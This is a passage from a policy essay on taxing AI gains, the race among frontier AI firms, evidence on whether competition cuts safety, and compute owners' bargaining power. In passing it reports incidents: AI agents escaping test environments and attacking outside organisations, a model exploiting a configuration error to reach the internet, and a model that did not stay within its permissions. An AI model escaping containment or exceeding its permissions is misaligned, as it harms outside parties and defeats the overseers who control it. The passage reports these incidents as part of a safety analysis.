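Norway's fund is also more diversified than Sanders's would be. It holds more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 for each citizen. It invests oil revenue in thousands of companies around the world, so Norwegians depend less on oil than they otherwise would. Sanders's fund would keep its AI shares, so the public's payments would depend on the success of a single industry. Zuckerman suspects that a public fund could end up protecting AI companies from regulation and competition. For example, voters who receive AI dividends might come to oppose rules that would reduce them.

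Governments could also tax the use of AI instead of its ownership or profits. A compute tax would charge companies for running chips, while a token tax would charge them for the small pieces of text that their models read and write. Unlike the Windfall Clause, either tax could raise money from a company that had never made a profit. A token tax on sales would mainly raise the cost of serving customers, whereas a compute tax could also raise the cost of the research that drives a race.

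## The case that taxes would not slow the race

A tax could raise a lot of money from AI companies without slowing any of them. Some critics think that the people leading the race want things a tax cannot take, or that untaxed foreign rivals would overtake the companies that paid. Others worry that a government with a share of AI profits would want the companies to move faster. Many people who want a slower race would prefer legal limits on its speed to a tax. The critics include economists, free-market think tanks, AI executives and safety researchers, and some of their objections conflict.

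### Racing for more than money

Mark Zuckerberg said it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars on AI, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk (Fortune, 2025). Someone willing to lose that much to avoid being late probably wouldn't slow down if a tax took part of the profits.

Other leaders race partly because they distrust whoever might win instead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, gives three examples. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented xAI as a correction to its competitors' faults. Sam Altman has described American AGI as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives.

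Tan calls this extra reason to go first the "saviour premium". In his model, a racer's gain from going first instead of second is

(chance that its own AGI is safe × prize) − cost + (its own chance of safety − its rival's) × harm from a catastrophe.

Suppose the prize for building AGI first is 100, building it costs 20, and each side would lose 200 in a catastrophe. A firm thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%. Its expected gain from going first is 100, which is an expected prize of 80, minus the building cost of 20, plus a saviour premium of 40 for lowering the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. A 75% tax on the prize would cut the expected prize to 20. Without the saviour premium, the firm would then gain nothing by going first. With the premium, it would still gain 40, and it would gain 20 even if the tax took the whole prize. Both rivals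 can reason this way, because each can believe it is the safer one, although at most one of them is right.

The premium also grows with the harm a catastrophe would do, so Tan expects a limited AI disaster to speed up a race between rivals who distrust each other. An incident in July 2026 partly tested this prediction. About 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a legal guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Amodei cited the incident when he called for slower development. Those responses were the opposite of what Tan predicted, but a temporary pause is weak evidence of how firms would behave if one of them were close to winning.

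Leaders also say that money matters. Amodei's September essay blamed "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom, a point Karpf (2026) noted with approval in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. In an earlier essay, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", according to Quartz. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that market incentives led both companies to protect their investors' future wealth. If so, the founders' original motives may not be a good guide to what the companies do now.

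A founder who cares only about the mission still has to raise money from people who care about returns. Anthropic has promised to spend about eleven times its current annual revenue on computing capacity, so it will probably need investors and lenders to keep that promise. If a tax reduced what they expected to earn, they would presumably provide less. Google and Meta depend less on outside money, because they have profits from older businesses and founders who control most of the votes. A tax on AI gains might therefore slow the independent firms most and leave the race more concentrated.

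The motive objection is a good reason to doubt that a tax would change what the leaders want, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would change what they could afford.

### Rivals abroad

Zuckerberg opposes any policy that slows American AI releases, "even by a month", because he thinks it could let foreign models race ahead, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He also runs a company that such a policy would restrict. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that trying to stay ahead of China can push safety aside, but also that the United States could lose its lead if it pauses until the risks are fully resolved.

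This objection conflicts with the previous one. A tax could help Chinese firms catch up only by slowing American firms, which is what the tax's supporters hope it would do.

How much a delay would matter depends on the size of the lead. Zuckerberg thinks that leads can be only weeks long, while Goldstein and Salib estimated that other developers match the best models after about six months. A month's delay would be much less likely to erase a six-month lead. Chinese companies also own only about 5% of the world's AI chips, or perhaps 13% including smuggled ones, which should make it harder for them to exploit a short American delay.

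A tax could also drive investment abroad. Investors can move their money most easily, by buying shares in foreign companies. Researchers respond to high pay, as Meta's multi-million-dollar job offers suggest, but moving to another country is harder than changing employers. Companies can't move a finished data centre, but they could build the next one abroad. Other governments would probably welcome it, because many are already paying to develop AI at home.

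But a company that left to avoid an American tax would still need advanced chips, and American firms design most of them. The US government restricts their export, and CNAS thinks the country's lead in chips and data centres gives it substantial influence over where AI capacity goes. This evidence shows what could move, but not how much would move at a given tax rate. If an American firm built its next data centre in Canada, the US Treasury might lose revenue, but Chinese firms would not gain chips.

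The objection is more serious if governments are also racing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described the same call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A tax on American firms would move some of the gains from shareholders to the Treasury without reducing the country's total, so it would give the US government no reason to slow down.

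Tan models two countries in this position. Suppose the earlier numbers apply, but both sides are equally likely to build a safe AGI. A country with no rival would deploy AGI only if the prize were worth more than 75, because of the one-in-five chance of losing 200. With a rival, each country would rather deploy first than second if the prize were worth more than 25. Between 25 and 75, both race to deploy a system they expect to leave them worse off than if nobody deployed one. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

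Tan suggests promising the loser a share of the prize. In this example, a promise of 40% would make both countries wait until the prize reached 125, the point at which deployment would benefit them jointly. At 50%, neither would have any reason to go first. He cites the Windfall Clause as a model, but such a clause would reduce the pressure on a rival country only if that country expected to receive some of the money, which it would not expect from an ordinary American tax.

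The promise would also be hard to enforce. Tan assumes that the winner would dominate the loser completely, so the winner could refuse to pay. If the winner couldn't dominate, the loser would keep something even without the promise, and the race would already be less desperate.

Scholars disagree about whether AGI would bring such dominance. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country with a huge AGI-driven advantage couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If so, a nuclear power that came second could still defend its independence. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a decisive first strike could start a conflict even if such a strike were impossible.

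The contributors also disagree about whether slowing down would make war less likely. Miles Brundage thinks fast competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which countries can't tell how far their rivals have got, and suggests that a faster, more open race might be more stable. If she is right, a tax that slowed the race could prolong the most dangerous period.

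### When the government profits from AI

A government that receives money from AI companies has a reason to want them to grow. Sanders and Schneier (2026) make this argument in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* against Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half of the companies' shares. (The co-author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They expect the managers of a fund that owned Nvidia shares to promote chip sales as eagerly as private investors do.

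Senator Sanders presents the same incentive as a benefit. According to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, he wrote that the fund and its payments to the public would grow as the companies grew. They would also shrink if the companies lost value. If a safety rule cut the value of his $7 trillion fund by 10%, the amount available to spend each year would eventually fall by $35 billion, or about $100 per American. Voters might notice that loss more than a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

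Free-market groups reach a similar conclusion but worry more about government power and lost competition than about speed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called a proposed government stake in OpenAI a recipe for "cronyism and regulatory capture". The American Action Forum warned that such stakes could protect established companies and discourage innovation. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, feared a "corporate-government fusion" that could use AI to watch and control citizens.

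Nathan Sanders and Schneier argue that Norway's public stakes in oil companies haven't made those companies greener, and that the government's dependence on them has inhibited action on climate change. They also say American public pension funds put returns ahead of the public interest. But Norway would depend on oil for taxes and jobs even if its government had never owned shares in oil companies, so its example is better evidence about dependence on an industry than about ownership.

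That weakens their own alternative, a tax on data centres' energy use or on the tokens that models process, because those taxes would also bring in more money as AI use grew. The US government already takes 21% of corporate profits, so it has some interest in AI companies' success without owning any of them. A large shareholder probably feels the temptation more strongly, because a share price can fall on the day the government announces a rule, while tax revenue falls only later, if the company earns less.

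Washington's recent investments are too new to show whether owning a stake in a company makes officials go easy on it. The government has announced about 30 such deals and is now Intel's largest shareholder, with roughly 10%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026. That gives officials a large gain to protect, but it isn't evidence that they have gone easy on Intel. OpenAI would also be a different kind of investment, because it is one of the leaders of its industry, while Intel was arguably a struggling company that the government wanted to rescue.

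OpenAI proposed giving the government 5% of its shares and hoped other AI firms would do the same. At the time, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. Axios pointed out that the government would gain a financial interest in those decisions, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a "political move". Tech Policy Press shares Zuckerman's suspicion that public stakes could protect AI companies from regulation, since a small stake may cost them less than strict rules, antitrust action or a forced break-up.

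The idea probably didn't begin as an attempt to influence that decision, although the timing looks suspicious. Altman reportedly first suggested it to Trump in early 2025, more than a year before the decision. A 5% stake would also change little for an administration that already opposes a slowdown. It would matter more to a later government that wanted to restrict the companies.

A government could reduce the conflict by separating the officials who manage its shares from those who regulate the companies, as Tech Policy Press recommends. It could also sell the shares and buy a wider range of investments, or collect the tax in cash. The objection is therefore strong against a fund that must keep its AI shares, but much weaker against a tax on AI profits.

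### Limiting speed directly

If speed is the danger, a government could limit it directly instead of taxing success. Gan's model supports this, because a common rule in the model makes firms far more willing to wait. Safety researchers such as Katzke and Futerman also want governments to agree on what not to build. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei calling regulation of every American frontier firm "the most effective method of pacing", because it would also bind firms that refused to cooperate.

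Under Amodei's plan, independent evaluators would first work inside each firm with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do. Firms in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and eventually other countries would join. Holland & Knight write that a limit might require a model that showed a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers unaided, to pass specified safety tests before its developer could continue. Firms could also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.

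In the United States, antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the effects of some agreements under the "rule of reason", but treat others, including those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their effects. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could count as a restriction on output, and if a court saw it that way, the law firm Holland & Knight thinks even a compelling safety argument would be unlikely to save it. Firms would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and set their own development timetables, but they would still be racing.

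Four consumers filed a proposed class action on 18 September 2026, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some discussions would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

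Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. *The American Conservative* shares Frazier's worry that strict rules favour established firms, and argues that Amodei's proposals would create a cartel. CNAS would prefer official guidance on when firms may coordinate on safety, rather than a general exemption.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to a voluntary agreement, but most of these legal problems would disappear if Congress set the limit itself, since a firm that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors. Congress would have to pass a tax too. Trump has supported public stakes in AI companies but rejected a slowdown, so sharing the money from AI may be easier to achieve than slowing its development.

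Verification is a harder problem, especially between countries. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to each country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies enforce standards that make military AI easier to recognise. Such standards would help prevent misunderstandings but would not slow anyone down. Within one country, the evaluators in Amodei's plan could see much more, provided they were independent of the firms they inspected.

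A limit that inspectors could verify might still fail near the end of a race. Tan argues that reliable monitoring would calm rivals while AGI was far off, because each could see that the other wasn't about to deploy it. But once monitoring showed that one side was close, the other might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything, so he would combine monitoring with a shared prize.

The best answer to the claim that a speed limit makes taxes unnecessary is that a tax would make the limit easier to enforce. A firm would gain less from secretly breaking the limit if a tax took much of the prize, so it would be less tempted to try. But the tax would do little to stop a founder who broke the limit out of fear of what a rival would build.

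## Does competition make firms cut safety in practice?

A tax on winning, a merger or a limit on development speed would do little for safety if competition did not make AI firms less careful. Most models of the race predict that it does, but nobody can observe the same firm both with and without competitors. Experiments can control the incentives, although the subjects are strangers playing for a few pounds. The recent decisions of AI firms are more direct evidence, but each has several possible causes. There are much longer records for airlines, banks and garages, but in those markets one company's mistake cannot ruin everyone.

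### People in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

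The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

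The table shows what players could expect from a nine-round race if they never changed their choice, and how often the 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One always Unsafe, one always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 109 and 5 | 61 each | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 each | 49 and 5 | 27 each | 55.8% |
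| 90% | 59 each | 12 and 5 | 7 each | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, always choosing Unsafe is better than always choosing Safe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player limited to these two strategies does best by matching the rival, so two players who trusted each other could both stay Safe and earn far more than if both always chose Unsafe. Yet people chose Unsafe more than half of the time even at 90%.

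One reason may be that players could mix Safe and Unsafe choices. Against a rival who was always Safe, a player could choose Unsafe once and win by half a step. At a maximum risk of 90%, that choice would carry a 10% chance of a setback but raise the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. A player with even a tiny lead won the whole prize, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so the experiment probably gave people a stronger reason to rush than firms have when rivals can catch up within months.

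The data did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%. People who accepted bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how the first players behaved. Its members chose Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often than the others, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. But 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

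A rival's last move was a much better predictor. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. People who worry about racing would expect this pattern, since one company's haste seems to spread to the other. But Fernández Domingos and Han found it in an exploratory analysis, and they caution that both players' earlier choices shape what each does next, so the figure does not measure cause and effect.

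The evidence that falling behind makes people rush is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Unsafe moves players faster, so reckless players tend to get ahead, which may hide some of the effect of falling behind.

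Every player had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show how people would behave with none or several. It also leaves out the hazard externality, because a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. People might be more careful if their haste could ruin someone else, or less careful if they thought a rival's haste would ruin them anyway.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for the human players. Models from the same company could also differ greatly, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano choosing Unsafe 54% of the time.

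Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which comes closer to testing whether more rivals mean more risk. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its decisions, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither model's rate rose steadily with group size. But the payoffs also changed with group size. If everyone chose Safe, each player earned a third of a point per round in a group of three, earned nothing in a group of four, and lost 0.2 points in a group of five. There were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, so the small differences could easily be due to chance.

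The wording of the instructions often affected the models' choices more than the race did. When Pham and colleagues described a model's imaginary executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the model chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often. They also tested how well one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules almost perfectly but was right only 22% of the time when updating the state of the race after a move, and 17% when calculating an expected payoff. A model that cannot work out the consequences of a choice is not really weighing speed against safety. These results are therefore better evidence of how language models respond to instructions than of how the people who run AI firms respond to rivals.

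### A promise that depends on rivals

Anthropic is the clearest example of an AI firm loosening a safety rule because of competition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out which safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. According to Semafor, the company would stop training a model that reached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also call this a commitment to pause.

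Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

The replacement depends on what rivals do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises a delay if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or no longer thought it had a significant lead. A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that had helped double the pace of AI progress.

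Anthropic also promises that if every competitor with such models has strong precautions, it will match those precautions. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not commit to one.

If Anthropic keeps this promise, it will be more careful when it has a clear lead than when several firms are about equally advanced. That supports the view that fewer close rivals would mean less risk. But leads in AI have usually lasted only months, so clear evidence that no rival is close may be rare. Anthropic could also change this promise, since it has just rewritten its earlier commitments.

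Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one firm paused while others went ahead, the firms with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the firm that paused would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. But Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It loosened the rule in advance because it expected the rule to put it at a competitive disadvantage.

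Anthropic also had reasons other than competition for its new policy. Anthropic (2026) said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for any company to build without government help, and that politicians had put competitiveness ahead of safety. A monopoly would face the same problems with tests and safeguards.

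A firm can also loosen a promise without removing a safeguard. Anthropic says it will keep or improve the protections it introduced in May 2025 against people using its models to make biological and chemical weapons. It had already warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi criticises the company for giving up hard commitments but thinks that openly dropping a promise is better than quietly breaking it later. The change is therefore good evidence that competition can make a firm promise less, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's current models are less safe as a result.

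Rivals can also push each other to add safeguards. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one, and that some companies added filters against biological weapons similar to its own. It calls this a "race to the top". Other pressures probably helped, since the British government was asking leading firms to publish safety policies at about the same time. Under its current policy, Anthropic will try to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, but won't necessarily delay a model to do it. Firms may be more willing to copy precautions that cost money than ones that delay a release.

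The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, reviewed nine developers in July 2026. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (Min, 2026) reports that the institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned internal "red lines" at which they had said they would stop. The institute warned that this could press other companies to lower their standards too. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) quotes the evaluators as saying the four firms were "moving the goalposts". We would expect four leading firms to retreat at about the same time if competition were the cause, but a government that had lost interest in safety rules could produce the same pattern.

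### Firms that slowed down

Later in 2026, several firms accepted delays while their rivals kept working. According to Axios, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted some higher-risk training for several weeks after its models broke into outside organisations during badly configured tests.

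Some people in the industry credited an open letter for these pauses, according to Fortune (2026). The letter asked for government help in building a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. Its signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it. But each company also had a serious incident to investigate, which would have been enough reason to pause. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to work at OpenAI, suggested that the pauses might be a success for the letter, but said the next one should come before any loss-of-control events.

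OpenAI stopped again in September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its closed test environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. Most reports date the incident to 20 September, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, so the stop lasted about four weeks at most and perhaps less than two.

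These pauses show that firms sometimes slow down despite competition. This fits the models of racing, in which even a firm with close rivals will wait if the delay removes enough danger. An AI agent that attacks other companies is an immediate danger to the firm that built it, which could face lawsuits, regulation and angry customers. It is much less certain that a firm would also pause for a danger that it had only predicted and that would mostly hurt other people.

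OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving it probably hurt OpenAI more than a brief pause in training, because the company gave up sales and attention. But a model that exceeds its permissions could delete customers' files or spend their money, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. Competition for customers may even encourage safety when it comes to faults that would harm them.

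Meta is a less convincing example. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He cited the delay to suggest that the industry did not need to slow down together. If he is right, firms can be trusted to wait when they should. But he had an interest in describing the delay this way, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company held back a model because it was dangerous or because it wasn't good enough.

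Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, drew the opposite conclusion. Anthropic committed to the first step of his plan, independent evaluators inside the firm, whatever others did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. This is another case of one firm's precaution spreading to a rival. But evaluators need not delay anything. Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone, and Amodei's plan leaves slowing down, the harder part, to later agreements with other firms.

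The White House Accord fits the same pattern. Its duties include an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Because all signatories accept the same duties, signing puts a company at little disadvantage to the others. But the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast firms develop AI, so it isn't evidence that firms will slow down despite competition. It might show that firms are willing to take on shared duties, or that they prefer a weak promise to a strict law.

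The firms' decisions suggest that competition affects some precautions much more than others. While racing, companies have added filters, outside reviewers and security measures, and have stopped briefly after frightening incidents. But they have been unwilling to promise a long delay that their rivals would not share, which is the most important precaution to anyone who thinks safety research needs years to catch up with AI.

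### Do larger firms get better safety grades?

If having more resources or fewer close rivals makes firms more careful, large firms should perhaps score better on safety than small ones. The Future of Life Institute's index offers a rough test. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on six subjects, including how they assess risk, what harm their products already do, and how they plan to control human-level AI. The table compares these grades with Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute the five largest users had at the end of 2025.

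| Developer | Safety grade, July 2026 | Compute used (million H100 equivalents) | Who owns or controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 1.19 | founders hold about 61% of votes |
| OpenAI | C | 1.74 | nonprofit foundation appoints the board |
| Google DeepMind | C | 1.58 | Alphabet |
| Meta | D+ | 1.00 | Meta, whose founder holds most votes |
| xAI | F | 0.62 | SpaceX |

The three developers with the most compute got the three best grades, though the largest of them did not get the best one. Mistral and DeepSeek, which are smaller, both got an F. This could mean that rich firms can afford more safety work, or that firms far behind the leaders skip it to catch up. Either explanation would support the case for fewer, larger firms.

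But companies also get better grades for explaining themselves. The evaluators used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, which xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not return. Mistral objected that the index does not suit developers that publish their models for anyone to use and change. A large company with a policy department will probably score higher on this kind of test even if its models are no safer.

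The type of owner seems to matter less than the individual company. Alphabet and Meta both own large older businesses that a catastrophe could destroy, yet their labs got different grades. Anthropic and xAI both began as independent start-ups, but Anthropic got the best grade and xAI one of the worst. Joining SpaceX does not seem to have helped xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh. Five companies are too few to separate the effects of size, ownership and leadership. None of the nine companies graded earned an A in any subject, and the evaluators judged all nine companies' efforts on existential threats to be "entirely inadequate". So even if size improves a firm's grade, the evaluators do not yet consider any of these firms safe.

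### Airlines, banks and emissions tests

Airlines are a useful comparison because their accidents are rare, serious and well recorded. Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was strongest among smaller carriers. A company short of money may spend less on maintenance or training. But bad management could also lower both profits and safety, so the link does not prove that financial pressure caused accidents.

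Rose measured profits, not the number of competitors, and an airline can lose money because fuel is expensive or the economy is weak. In 1978, Congress let American airlines choose their own routes and fares, which sharply increased competition, yet the industry's accident rate continued its long decline. The government still licensed pilots and inspected aircraft, which limited how much money an airline could save by cutting safety. This suggests that competition is less dangerous where regulators enforce a minimum standard, but AI does not yet have inspectors with comparable experience or powers.

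The comparison with profits is also imperfect. Investors have given frontier AI firms vast amounts of money before they earned much, so an unprofitable AI firm can still afford a safety team. Rose's result would become more relevant if investors became less willing to fund losses, particularly for a firm with spending commitments as large as Anthropic's.

Studies of banks are more relevant to the argument that a firm with a valuable position will protect it. Suppose the right to stay in business is worth 100 to a bank, and a risky loan would earn it an extra 4 but add a 5% chance of failure. The added risk would cost the bank 5 in expected future profits, so it does not make the loan. If new competitors reduce the value of staying in business to 60, the expected loss falls to 3 and the bank makes the loan.

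Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) tested this idea on large American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, when states and the federal government were removing limits on competition. Keeley estimated a bank's market power from how far its market value exceeded the book value of its assets. Banks with more market power kept more capital to cover losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests depositors thought them less likely to fail.

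John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló challenged the theory behind this result in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), pointing out that borrowers also choose how much risk to take. A bank with few competitors can charge more for loans, which leaves borrowers with less to gain from safe projects and gives them a reason to choose riskier ones. More of them then fail to repay, so competition can make banks safer by lowering interest rates. Their paper presents a mathematical model and does not overturn Keeley's data, but it shows that competition could make banks either safer or riskier. Martinez-Miera and Repullo added in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010) that lower rates also leave banks with less income to cover bad loans. In their model, some competition can make banks safer, while a great deal makes them riskier.

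Keeley's mechanism probably applies to AI more directly than Boyd and De Nicoló's. Anthropic has a lot to lose, but much of its market value rests on the hope that it will do well in the race, so protecting that value may require speed as well as care. A bank, by contrast, can usually keep its licence without being overtaken. The equivalent of Boyd and De Nicoló's borrowers would be businesses that pay a dominant AI company high prices and save money by supervising its systems less. That could cause accidents, but it would have little effect on how fast frontier firms race.

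Vehicle emissions tests resemble AI in a different way, because a careless test mainly harms the people who breathe the exhaust, not the garage's customer, who wants the car to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which helps explain their leniency. The state limited the price of a test, so garages could not easily compete by charging less.

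This is probably the best evidence from another industry that competition can reduce safety when customers do not bear the harm. AI customers may similarly prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, even if some of those requests endanger other people. But they would avoid a model that damaged their own business, so the comparison fits misuse better than faults customers can see. It is also weak evidence about a race for a single large prize, since a garage that passes one more car gains only one more fee.

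The companies that audit AI firms may be the closest match to the garages. The White House Accord requires outside auditors, and Anthropic's policy calls for outside reviewers of some of its risk reports. If AI firms choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who fails a model could lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Anthropic says its reviewers must be free of major conflicts of interest, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewer. A government could go further and assign auditors itself, so that a firm could not replace a strict one.

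## Can owners of compute make AI firms safer or slower?

Owners of compute may have more leverage over an AI firm than its auditor does, because the firm may be able to hire another auditor but can't train a leading system without chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the hyperscalers for chips. These owners could in principle refuse to supply a firm until it took more care. The threat would be weaker if the firm could easily get chips elsewhere, and an owner might not want to make it.

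### How bargaining power works

In a negotiation, each side's power comes mostly from what it could do without the deal. Suppose an AI firm could earn 100 with a supplier's chips and nothing without them, while the supplier could rent the same chips to someone else for 40. A deal creates a gain of 60, and if the two sides split that gain equally, the firm pays 70 and keeps 30.

Now suppose a second supplier offers equivalent chips for 50. The firm could keep 50 without the first supplier, so a deal with the first supplier creates a gain of only 10. If the firm and the first supplier split that gain equally, the firm pays 45 and keeps 55. If several suppliers would each accept 40, competition pushes the rent down to 40.

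| The firm's other options | Rent | Firm keeps | Costliest safety condition a supplier could impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| One other supplier, asking 50 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Several other suppliers, asking 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 |

The last column shows how much a safety condition could cost before the deal stopped being worthwhile. A sole supplier could insist on extra tests that cost the firm 20. The gain would shrink to 40 and the rent would fall to 60, so the supplier would in effect pay for half of the tests. But if a second supplier offered chips for 50 without requiring tests, the firm would go there instead. The first supplier could impose the tests only if the second did too. Chip owners therefore face a race of their own, because an owner that is strict alone loses business.

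### Hold-up and long contracts

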